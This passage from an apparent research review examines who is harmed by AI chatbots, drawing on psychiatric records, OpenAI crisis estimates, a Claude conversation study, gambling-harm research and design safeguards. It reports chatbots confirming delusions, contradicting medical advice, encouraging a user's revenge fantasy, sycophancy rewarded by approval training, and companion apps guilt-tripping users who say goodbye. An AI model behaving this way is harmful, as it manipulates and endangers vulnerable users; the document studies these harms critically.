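The clearest difference is in the first row. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable. This is plausible because someone whose beliefs are only starting to shift may still be looking for a second opinion. But doctors may also ask new patients more about their recent habits than they ask patients they have treated for years.

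A person in a first psychotic episode may already have been unwell. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, including at least 14 of the 17 in a first episode, although some may have started medication only when the episode began. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and had triggered new symptoms in only three previously healthy people. In another six, the chatbot had become the subject of the delusion.

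Researchers screened the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 for whom chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Delusions were the most common problem, with 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm, with six. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, considers chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

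Both studies looked only at people in psychiatric care, so they would have missed anyone who became deluded and recovered without treatment. News reports cover a different set of people but leave out most of the medical history. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 articles about 36 cases, most of them deaths by suicide. A history of mental illness was stated in 12 articles, implied in four and denied in eight, while the other 47 gave no usable information. Several articles could describe the same person, so these counts don't show what share of the people had a history of mental illness.

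Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* cites a Vanderbilt psychologist who, in one year, saw seven patients whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI. Some had no earlier mental illness. These patients may be among the 28 in the Vanderbilt study.

### Sleep loss, drugs and mania

Neither study of patient records reports how many patients were short of sleep or isolated, so the evidence on sleep loss and isolation comes mostly from single cases. *You're Not Crazy*, a 2025 case report, describes a 26-year-old woman with depression, anxiety and ADHD but no history of psychosis. After long sessions with a chatbot, she came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. She was also short of sleep and taking a prescription stimulant.

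The woman described in PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion* recovered with treatment, but her psychosis returned three months later. By then she had gone back to the chatbot and lost sleep while traveling, and her psychiatrist had let her restart her ADHD medication. If a problem returns when a person resumes a drug, that is fairly good evidence that the drug caused it, and the same reasoning applies to chatbots. But in her case the chatbot use, sleep loss and medication all returned together, so any of them could have caused the relapse.

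Drugs can be the main cause of a delusional episode. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with drug-induced mania, a state of abnormally high energy and mood in which people often sleep little. The chatbot didn't start the episode, but it supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, which could make a patient harder to treat. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026), another case report, describes a 13-year-old girl who had not slept for a week.

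Mania and sleep loss could also explain why people use a chatbot heavily. Someone who is awake at 4 a.m. and full of ideas has few people to talk to. The long conversations may be an early symptom, a cause of further sleep loss, or both. The psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, who described the bereaved woman's case call this a "chicken and egg" problem in the university's article *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

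### How many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis?

The largest counts come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, which gives the approximate numbers in the last column:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
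| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The three groups overlap, so the numbers shouldn't be added. Small detection errors can also distort them. Suppose 500 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 400 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, that adds about 300 people. The company would then report 700 in a million, or 0.07%, although nearly half of those flagged had no such signs. OpenAI warns that its detection produces false positives and that the estimates may change substantially. It does not seem to have published newer estimates.

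As with the deaths of teenagers who had used chatbots, even exact counts wouldn't show whether ChatGPT causes crises, because some would happen anyway. To interpret the 0.15% with signs of suicidal planning, we would need the rate among similar people who don't use ChatGPT. If that rate were 0.10%, ChatGPT might be making people worse, or suicidal people might be more likely to open it. If it were 0.20%, ChatGPT might be helping, or the people in the worst state might not be using it.

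Clinical cases are also weak evidence that chatbots cause these crises, because chatbot use is common. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports that surveys suggest roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for their mental health, though some of the surveys covered only people who already used chatbots. At that rate, a clinic that treats 200 people a year for a first psychotic episode would see 50 to 100 who had used a chatbot this way, even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. A rise in cases is weak evidence too, because more people use chatbots each year and more doctors ask about them.

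Bergson and colleagues' figure of 0.013% (28 cases among 215,712 patients) and OpenAI's 0.07% don't support each other, although Bergson and colleagues say they converge. The first is the share of patients whose doctors happened to write down a harmful interaction over more than three years, while the second is the share of users with possible symptoms in a single week.

### Vulnerability and distortion in Claude conversations

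Comparing conversations with one another gives some idea of which users are at higher risk. In January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations from one week with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers worked. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger one rated the rest on several scales with four levels, from none to severe. The upper levels of three of them were:

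| Scale | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Acute distress, major upheaval or impaired decision-making | Acute crisis or imminent danger |
| Attachment | Strong emotional bond that replaces human relationships | Sense of identity bound up with the AI |
| Reliance | Difficulty functioning without the AI, distress when it is unavailable | Unable to get through the day without it |

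The same model rated whether the conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Distortion of beliefs counted as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion, and distortion of actions did if the user handed many personal decisions to the AI.

About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, and about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs. About one in 2,100 (0.048%) showed signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief or acted on one. These figures are for conversations rather than people, and the researchers couldn't follow a person from one conversation to the next.

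Moderate or severe potential for distortion was more common in conversations where users were more vulnerable or more reliant on the AI, and it mostly increased with attachment too. Among these conversations, signs that distortion had occurred were most strongly linked to attachment and to treating the AI as an authority. People may turn to a chatbot because of a crisis, but their trust in it determines whether they believe what it tells them.

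Few of the vulnerable users seemed to be completely alone, and most had some support from other people, but with gaps. Support had collapsed in about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, and less often in those with moderate or severe vulnerability. Isolation may therefore be more closely linked to depending on the AI than to being in crisis.

The conversations resembled the proposed loop. When users' beliefs were at risk of distortion, users most often sought confirmation, received it and built on it, and the distortion usually escalated. In some cases Claude treated technical glitches or coincidences as proof of surveillance. Conversations that distorted users' choices were steadier, with users repeatedly asking what to do or what to write to a partner. Some later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted.

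The same model rated vulnerability and distortion from the same text, so a single message about being followed could raise both scores and inflate the association between them. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, but that is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels. The study also can't show whether Claude treats vulnerable people worse or whether they more often ask it to confirm doubtful beliefs.

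Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and so did those in which people seemed to have adopted a false belief. Training on such ratings could therefore reward replies that reinforce the distortion. In a test, a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies neither clearly encouraged nor clearly discouraged them.

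Reliance on a chatbot is much more common than visible harm. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 conversations that 110 adults donated from Replika and Character.AI, excluding pure role-play. Behaviors associated with relying too much on the AI appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but signs of harm appeared in only 10.5%. No single behavior reliably indicated harm.

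### Disabled, autistic and bereaved people

Very little is known about the risk to people with dementia, other cognitive impairments or intellectual disabilities. Of the 71 news articles that Chung and colleagues reviewed, one mentioned cognitive impairment and two mentioned a neurodevelopmental condition, a category that includes autism and ADHD. This doesn't mean these groups are safe. Journalists may not have asked about these conditions, and people can donate a chat log only if they recognize that something went wrong and can find and upload the file.

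People with dementia may find it harder to check a chatbot's claims or to remember that a relative has already disproved them, but those who need daily care may have someone nearby to notice a strange new belief. For autistic people, a patient conversation partner that makes few social demands might be a relief, or it might take the place of people who would question a mistaken idea. These are guesses, because none of the studies gives separate results for either group.

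There is slightly more evidence on bereavement. Someone who longs to hear from a person who has died has a strong reason to believe a chatbot that says this is possible, and may also have lost the person who would have expressed doubt. Besides the woman who thought she was talking to her brother, Sharma and colleagues found users who came to believe that dead people were alive and stalking them. Their summaries of severe vulnerability also include bereavement among the crises users described.

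People can grieve for the chatbot too. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping after the companion app Soulmate closed. One user in Moore and colleagues' study believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and he wanted to kill people there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, then take revenge with her if he still wanted to. No study has measured whether bereaved people have problems with chatbots more often than other users do, or how many find comfort in them.

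### People who say a chatbot helped

Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which users of companion apps said that the apps had eased their suicidal thoughts. In the Danish records, 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive for their mental health, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness, compared with 38 who seemed to have been harmed.

Trials provide better evidence of benefit, but they involve less severe problems and usually purpose-built chatbots. Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms in adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, compared with people on a waiting list. Chung and colleagues cite a review that also found short-term improvements in depression and anxiety, but the trials it covered had not systematically monitored harm. Those trials therefore can't show that such chatbots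 are safe for someone who is psychotic or suicidal.

Stories of rescue are as hard to interpret as stories of harm. People who died can't report that a chatbot failed them, and people it helped through a crisis may never appear in hospital records. Chatbots may prevent some suicides and contribute to others.

*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, points out that an affirming tone can make it easier for patients to open up but can also echo a delusion back to them. Someone who is ashamed of suicidal thoughts may need that warmth to mention them at all. For someone who believes the neighbors are spying, warmth is safe only if the chatbot doesn't also agree that they are.

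## Are the same people at risk from every product, and can they be identified in advance?

The people at risk are only partly the same from product to product. Distressed people seem to be at higher risk from most of these products, but other risk factors matter a lot for one product and hardly at all for another. Even the best risk factors are poor predictors of which individuals will be harmed.

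### Comparing the risk factors

The table gives rough ratings of how well each characteristic predicts harm or problematic use for each product, based on the studies discussed so far. "Strong" means a clear link in several studies or in one large study. "Weak" means the link is small, is poorly supported or disappears once researchers account for other factors. "Mixed" means results conflict, and "untested" means none of these studies examined the link directly.

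| Characteristic | Gambling | Social media | Loot boxes | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsivity | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Weak |
| Distress | Strong | Strong | Mixed | Strong |
| Isolation | Mixed | Mixed | Weak | Mixed |
| Youth | Weak | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Poverty | Weak | Weak | Weak | Untested |
| Escape as a motive | Mixed | Untested | Mixed | Strong |
| Attachment anxiety | Untested | Untested | Untested | Weak |
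| Earlier addiction | Strong | Mixed | Strong | Weak |

The evidence is most consistent for distress. For chatbots, the rating is based on several surveys and on the Chinese study in which adolescents with more mental health problems later became more dependent on AI. The year-long study by Suh and colleagues found no clear link, but it was too small to outweigh these. A "strong" rating doesn't mean that the distress came first, and whether it did is still disputed for gambling.

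Impulsivity is the risk factor that differs most between products. It is a leading predictor of gambling harm but had almost no correlation with later chatbot problems. This may be because acting rashly at a gambling machine costs money within seconds, but sending a chatbot a rash message usually does no harm.

The effect of age also varies by product. Henzel and Håkansson (2021), in *Hooked on virtual social life*, surveyed 2,002 Swedes and found problematic social media use in 20% of those aged 16 to 19 but under 1% of those aged 50 or over. With chatbots, the two studies that followed adults over time found more problems among older users.

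Some gaps in the table come from the studies' methods. The Swedish survey's questionnaire counts using social media to forget personal problems as a symptom of problematic use, so it can't show whether wanting to escape leads to such use. Suh and colleagues recorded people's incomes but did not use them as a predictor.

### Do these problems occur in the same people?

The groups at risk from different products overlap, but only partly. In the Swedish survey, 38% of the 101 problematic social media users also had a gaming problem, compared with 3% of everyone else. Most of the problematic social media users had no gaming problem, and the same figures imply that about 60% of the problem gamers had no problem with social media.

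Henzel and Håkansson also report a correlation of 0.65 between gaming and gambling problems. This is surprisingly high, and the paper's figures for problem gambling are inconsistent, so the correlation needs confirming. But *Associations between Problematic Gambling, Gaming, and Internet Use* (Karlsson, Broman and Håkansson, 2019) also found that Swedes with gambling problems were more likely to have problems with both gaming and internet use, and each link remained after adjustment for the other.

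Links with alcohol and drugs are less consistent. *Co-occurrences of substance use and other potentially addictive behaviors* studied 3,003 Hungarian adolescents and young adults. It reports links between smoking and gambling and between cannabis and online gaming, but none between smoking and online gaming. In the Swedish survey, people who had felt a need for help with alcohol or drugs had more problems with social media, but the link was no longer clear after adjustment for age, distress and other factors.

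Surveys can overestimate the overlap because the questions about each product are similar. Careless answers also inflate it, because someone who ticks "very often" for every question appears to have every problem. In the Alberta gambling survey, 29% of the people who finished failed at least one attention or consistency check, and Browne and colleagues excluded them.

There is little evidence on chatbots. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which dependence on chatbots was moderately correlated with dependence on the internet and on smartphones. But people use chatbots on the internet, often on a phone, so these measures partly cover the same behavior. Dagnino and colleagues add that most questionnaires on problematic AI use borrow addiction criteria, on the untested assumption that chatbot problems resemble gambling or gaming problems. To settle this, researchers would have to measure problems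 with all four products in the same people.

Even people who call themselves addicted to chatbots differ. Shen and colleagues sorted Reddit entries into three types. In 125 entries, people were absorbed in role-play, and some had already struggled with excessive daydreaming. In 86, people were attached to a chatbot companion, often because they were lonely. In 13, people couldn't stop asking for information. A screening test based on gambling research would probably miss many of the daydreamers.

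### Two explanations for the overlap

The psychologist Matthias Brand and colleagues developed the I-PACE model for internet-related disorders. It explains problematic use as an interaction of person, affect, cognition and execution. In Vasiliu's summary, a person's biology and psychology make them vulnerable, and coping styles and biased beliefs reduce or increase that vulnerability. Certain situations then trigger feelings and thoughts that lead to use, while self-control weakens.

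Suppose an anxious man has a bad day at work. He feels low, expects a chatbot to cheer him up, and it does. On his next bad day, he feels the urge to use it sooner, and after many repetitions he finds the urge hard to resist. Under the model, people with poor self-control should be at higher risk from chatbots, as they are from gambling. The model also suggests his habit could outlast the trouble at work.

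Daniel Kardefelt-Winther's theory of compensatory internet use holds that people go online to escape problems or meet needs that they can't meet elsewhere. *Connecting self-esteem to problematic AI chatbot use* explains that, on this view, much of what looks like addiction is an ordinary change in how people communicate and entertain themselves. The theory predicts that chatbots will cause the most trouble for people who use them to make up for something missing from their lives, even if they have good self-control and have never been addicted to anything. Their use should become less of a problem when that thing is no longer missing.

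The results on motives fit the compensation theory better. Using AI for company or escape predicted later problems, but impulsivity did not. Replacing what the chatbot provided also seems to help. Shen and colleagues found that 18 of 19 entries about taking up hobbies or similar activities, such as writing stories, called this helpful, compared with 13 of 28 about simply trying to break the habit. However, people may be more likely to post about a new hobby if it worked.

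I-PACE can still explain some of the results, because it allows traits to act indirectly. In the study by Suh and colleagues, more impulsive people were somewhat more likely to use AI for escape (a correlation of 0.24) and for company (0.25). Neither link remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. More seriously, the model covers so many traits, feelings and beliefs that almost any risk factor would fit it.

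Many observations fit both theories. When Replika removed erotic role-play from its app, users described grief, anger and distress. Vasiliu compares these reactions to withdrawal but notes that many users had turned to Replika because of loneliness, trauma or unmet needs. Researchers could test the theories better by helping some lonely heavy users find company, then seeing whether they use the chatbot less than similar people who got no help. If they were less lonely but still couldn't stop, that would count against the compensation theory.

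### Where the comparison with older products fails

Trying to win back losses is one of the main things that keeps gamblers playing. Chatbot users usually place no bets, so they don't have this motive. They also have no mounting gambling debts to alert them or their families to a problem. Subscriptions and paid extras can cost a lot, but someone can have a serious problem with a chatbot that is free.

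The products also differ in how they reward users. A gambling machine pays out unpredictably, and a post on social media may get no response, whereas a chatbot answers every time. Vasiliu describes a theory that chatbots are still similarly unpredictable, because the quality of their answers varies and an almost satisfactory answer works like a near miss. This theory is speculative, and even on gambling machines, near misses have mixed effects.

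Chatbots differ from older products mainly in that they adapt to each person. A gambling machine offers a widow and a student the same game, but a chatbot can be a patient listener for the widow and a fantasy character for the student. It may therefore appeal to people whom no single older product would have attracted. It can also learn private facts, such as a recent death or a fear of being left. Social media companies infer a lot about their users too, but people tell chatbots such things directly. A chatbot could use these facts to exploit a weakness or to detect that someone needs help.

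Finally, chatbots are useful. Someone with a gambling problem can give up slot machines without losing much, but a programmer may need a chatbot for work. Heavy use is therefore a less reliable warning sign for chatbots than for gambling, and abstinence is a less practical remedy.

The table also contains little evidence about delusions or suicidal crises, because most of the studies behind it measured overspending, compulsive use or dependence. A history of psychosis or mania is a more relevant warning sign for delusions than any finding from research on loot boxes.

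### Why screening mostly flags the wrong people

Suppose a company screens 100,000 users, of whom 3,000 (3%) are at risk. The screen catches 2,400 of them (80%) and misses 600. It also wrongly flags 9,700 (10%) of the other 97,000 users. Only about one in five of the 12,100 people flagged is at risk.

In general, if a share $p$ of users is at risk, and the screen flags a share $s$ of them and a share $f$ of everyone else, then

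$$\text{share of flagged users who are at risk}=\frac{p\,s}{p\,s+(1-p)\,f}$$

Reducing false alarms helps a great deal. If the screen wrongly flagged only 1% of users who were not at risk, about 71% of flagged users would be at risk. But the rarer the problem, the smaller that share. If only one user in 1,000 were at risk, the original screen would flag 10,070 people, of whom 80 would be at risk.

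These error rates are optimistic for a screen based on personal characteristics, because these characteristics explained little of the problematic chatbot use in the study by Suh and colleagues. Online casinos have an easier task, since they can see every bet. Even so, Murch, French and Kairouz (2025), in *Online Gamblers’ Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, conclude that many existing systems for detecting gambling harm need to improve before Canadian online gamblers would consider them ready for use.

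A poor screen can still be worthwhile if the response to a flag is mild. Showing 9,700 people an unnecessary reminder to take a break would do little harm, but locking them out of their accounts would do much more.

### A vulnerable group or a vulnerable state?

One way to protect people is to identify vulnerable groups, such as children or people with a psychotic illness, and give them extra safeguards. Another is to treat vulnerability as a state that anyone may enter. The legal scholar Natali Helberger and colleagues take the second view in their work on digital vulnerability. They argue that vulnerability depends on people's circumstances and on how a service is designed.

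People's circumstances change quickly. In the study by Suh and colleagues, 54 of the 114 participants reported a mental health condition at the start. About 14 months later, 77 did, including 25 who had not reported one before. Asking about mental health only at sign-up would have missed about a third of those 77. Price and colleagues report that cohort studies also found considerable movement into and out of problem gambling.

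But vulnerability is partly stable. Many people who enter the high-risk category for gambling have been there before. Motives for using AI were also fairly stable in Suh and colleagues' study, with a correlation of 0.75 between answers given a year apart. Asking why someone uses a chatbot may therefore be more informative than asking about their personality, though some people won't know or won't say. Suh and colleagues suggest watching for a shift toward emotional use instead of trying to profile people in advance.

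The better approach depends on the harm. For emotional dependence, the evidence favors treating vulnerability as a state, because fixed traits predict dependence poorly. For delusions, the case for protecting a known group, people with a psychiatric history, is stronger. But safeguards limited to people diagnosed with psychosis would come too late for anyone in a first episode. Treating everyone as potentially vulnerable avoids this problem but gives no guidance on whom to help first.

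### Does most of the harm fall on low-risk people?

Protecting only high-risk people can also miss most of the harm. Suppose a chatbot harms 10% of 3,000 high-risk users and 1% of 97,000 others. That is 300 high-risk users and 970 others, so about three-quarters of those harmed are from the low-risk group. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose called this the prevention paradox. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* gives the example of alcohol, where moderate drinkers account for most of the disease burden because there are so many of them.

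Researchers disagree about whether the prevention paradox holds for gambling. Browne and Rockloff (2018), in *Prevalence of gambling-related harm provides evidence for the prevention paradox*, asked 1,524 Australian gamblers about 72 possible harms. Lower-risk gamblers as a group accounted for more cases of most harms than problem gamblers did, including losing a job and needing emergency welfare. Some rare and severe harms were exceptions.

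Delfabbro and King (2017), in *Prevention paradox logic and problem gambling*, had already objected to earlier evidence of this kind, arguing that some studies misclassified people as low-risk and used too low a threshold for harm. They also criticized yes-or-no questions, which count someone who sold belongings once the same as someone who does so every month. These objections are serious, because spending a little less on other entertainment is much less harmful than losing a home.

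In *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement*, Browne, Rawat and colleagues (2021) reply that researchers should measure how much each person's well-being suffers instead of counting harms. They cite one study that attributed 46.2% of the total loss of well-being to low-risk gamblers, 38.5% to moderate-risk gamblers and 15.3% to problem gamblers. In another study, a problem gambler lost about 3.4 times as much quality of life as a low-risk gambler. At that ratio, low-risk gamblers lose more in total than problem gamblers if there are more than 3.4 times as many of them.

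However, gambling may not have caused all of the low-risk gamblers' lower well-being, and Browne and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to account properly for other conditions, such as alcohol abuse. The result also depends on who counts as a problem gambler. This research used a cutoff of 8 on the usual questionnaire, while the surveys of gambling spending used a cutoff of 3. With the lower cutoff, problem gamblers would include the moderate-risk group and account for 53.8% of the loss, so the paradox would no longer hold.

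The paradox therefore seems to hold for mild and moderate gambling harms but not for the worst ones. *Is there a health inequality in gambling related harms?*, a systematic review, similarly found that most harms occurred among lower-risk gamblers but the most severe usually occurred among problem gamblers. Chatbot harms may follow the same pattern, with slight over-reliance spread across many ordinary users and psychotic episodes concentrated among people who were already ill, but no one has measured this.

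Measures that apply to everyone can also reach the people at highest risk, without anyone having to identify them first. Kesaite and colleagues report that young people in Norway gambled less often after the country banned gambling machines from accepting banknotes in 2006. The drop occurred at low, intermediate and high levels of gambling.

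## How should chatbots be designed to protect the most vulnerable users?

A chatbot company can also protect vulnerable users without identifying them, by changing how its product treats everyone. The best-supported change is to stop companion chatbots from pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye. In experiments, this pressure kept people talking without making the conversation more enjoyable. For most other measures, the evidence shows at best that the chatbot's replies improved, not that users were better off.

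### What the chatbot learns to maximize

During training, a developer usually rewards a chatbot for several things, such as accuracy, safety and users' approval, and decides how much each counts. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the developer's main measure and 0.4 on predicted approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply scores higher on the main measure, but if approval makes up 30% of the total, the flattering reply scores higher overall, 0.69 to 0.68. OpenAI gives roughly this explanation for its sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025.

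After withdrawing the GPT‑4o update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also added tests for sycophancy before each launch and promised to block launches over problems with a model's personality, even when A/B tests look good.

Long-term satisfaction is a better target than approval of a single reply, but someone who depends on a chatbot may be satisfied with it for months. Rewarding long-term satisfaction could even teach a chatbot to create that dependence. Sleep and time with friends would be safer measures, because dependence is unlikely to improve them. But they are hard to use as rewards, because nobody can tell which of several thousand messages made a person sleep badly. They are more practical for choosing between two versions of a chatbot.

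Developers can also stop training chatbots to earn thumbs-up ratings in personal conversations. In the study of Claude, conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs or choices got more thumbs-up than average, so these ratings are least reliable in the conversations where mistakes can do the most harm. Developers would lose some information, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they could still read the thumbs-down ratings to find faults without training the chatbot to seek approval.

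### Less relationship-seeking

Kirk and colleagues' trial, in which a moderately warm chatbot produced the most attachment, is the main reason to make chatbots less relationship-seeking by default. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to encourage contact with other people. If a user says they prefer talking to AI, the model is now supposed to answer kindly but add that it can't replace the people in their life. OpenAI tested the update on difficult conversations, and clinicians separately compared its replies with GPT-4o's:

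| Type of conversation | Acceptable replies, August 2025 version | Acceptable replies, October 2025 version | Reduction in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% | 39% |

These are large improvements, but the first two columns come from an automated test of whether the model follows OpenAI's own rules. The clinicians found smaller gains against a different baseline, and they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. None of the figures measures whether users became less dependent.

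Removing romance alone would probably not be enough, because a chatbot that never flirts can still take over someone's decisions. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used language models to analyze Reddit posts about AI companions by the role each companion played. Posts about romantic partners often described strong attachment (15%), but disruption to daily life came up most often with companions that acted as coaches (25%) or guardians (19%). The researchers inferred these problems from short posts, and people may have been more likely to turn to a coach when their lives were already going badly.

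De Freitas suggests keeping the features that comfort people, such as constant availability and empathic replies, and removing those that exploit their wish to give care, such as pretending to be hurt when users leave. This distinction is useful, but availability and validation can also harm someone who is awake all night with a delusion.

### How a chatbot says goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of closing the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat records, and in more than half of some of the longest conversations. A company can therefore often tell when a user is about to leave.

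The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers checked whether the companion's answer used guilt, fear of missing out or similar pressure. They found such pressure in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. They found none on the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

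The audit doesn't show that the companies planned this. A model trained on romantic fiction or rewarded for long conversations might do it anyway. But Flourish shows that a companion doesn't have to do it.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies and could leave or carry on. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read similar exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app:

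| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint at something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

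Every form of pressure kept people chatting longer than a neutral goodbye did. They stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, as if they might hurt the chatbot's feelings.

The most effective reply, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", did not make people more inclined to quit the app, so companies can't rely on unhappy customers to alert them to the problem. In another experiment, the reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't require an established relationship.

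In the paper, these tactics raised engagement by up to 14 times, but that multiple is large because people wrote almost nothing after a neutral goodbye. The largest effect was about 80 extra seconds, on a single occasion, among ordinary adults. De Freitas predicts a larger effect on people who are already attached, but these experiments didn't test that. Even so, a plain goodbye reduces use only a little and takes away nothing that users seem to value.

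### Breaks and limits

In August 2025, OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users a pop-up during long sessions that asks whether it's a good time for a break. One of its two buttons lets them keep chatting. OpenAI's announcement includes no figures on whether people stop.

Gambling research suggests that such messages help some people but may not help those who need them most. *What is known about population level programs designed to address gambling-related harm* (Clune, Ratnaike and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2018 study of gamblers who had set their own spending limits. Those who got personal feedback when they passed 80% of their limit later gambled less than similar people who got none. But the highest-spending group showed no significant change.

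Clune and colleagues also describe an overview of 30 earlier reviews, which found that pop-up messages were the most promising way to get gamblers to restrict themselves. Strongly worded warnings from medical or government bodies, unlike OpenAI's friendly question, looked best. Gamblers can also sign up to be barred from gambling altogether, but few do, and many of them break the ban. The evidence for all these measures is thin. Clune and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the more than 160 studies they included, only eight of which were randomized trials.

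The best evidence for offering limits is Allcott and colleagues' experiment, in which self-set limits reduced social media use. A chatbot could likewise let users choose in advance a daily limit or bedtime that is hard to override in the moment. This should help people who want to stop and can't, but it won't help those whose delusions leave them with no wish to stop.

A strict limit could also cut off a suicidal person in the middle of a conversation. A safer version would end role-play and casual chat but still let people reach crisis support.

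### Getting other people involved

Most assistants now direct people in crisis to helplines, but that may not be enough. Someone who ignores a helpline number might still respond to a friend. In the Raine case, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had pointed the teenager to help more than 100 times.

In May 2026, OpenAI began letting adult ChatGPT users choose a friend, relative or caregiver whom it may alert to a risk of self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the contact must first accept the role. If the system later detects a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact gets a short message that says self-harm came up and encourages them to check in, but includes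 none of the chat.

This design respects people's choices and limits what the contact learns, but OpenAI reports no results for it. It can't help people who have nobody to name, and it covers self-harm but not delusions. Users can also remove their contact at any time, including during a psychotic episode that makes them suspicious of their family. Companies could partly address this by inviting everyone to choose a contact when they sign up, while they are well.

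Staff who review alerts have to read very private conversations, and people who know this may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts. They would then lose both the alert and any help the chatbot could have given. To judge the trusted-contact feature, researchers would have to compare people who were offered it with similar people who were not, and check both whether they were safer and whether they still confided in the chatbot.

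### Detection can protect or exploit

A company that can detect loneliness can suggest that a user call a friend, or it can offer her a more affectionate companion for $20 a month. When she says goodbye, the chatbot should simply say goodbye back, but the company can also use that moment to try to keep her in the conversation.

A company can forbid its sales and retention teams from using signs of distress, and it can keep flags for distress out of the data that personalizes the chatbot. These rules are sensible but incomplete, because the chatbot could still learn to single out lonely users from the conversation itself, as Williams and colleagues' experiments suggest. The training target therefore matters more than access to the flags. If training doesn't reward a chatbot for keeping lonely people talking, it is less likely to learn how. An outside auditor could test whether lonely users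 get more sales offers or more pressure to stay than other users do.

How much privacy users lose depends on what happens after a chatbot detects distress. It can respond well without storing anything new, but spotting a gradual decline requires some kind of record. OpenAI now uses "safety summaries" to recognize risks that become clear only over time, and limits them to self-harm and harm to others. Alerting someone outside the conversation intrudes most on privacy, and a false alarm can't be taken back. Because false alarms are common when a problem is rare, it is reasonable to respond to weak signs of distress within the conversation and to have a person check before anyone else is told.

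### When a companion changes overnight

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with users now replied "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared posts from before and after the change and found more signs of mourning and poor mental health afterward. Reddit moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. Seven weeks after the order, Replika let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

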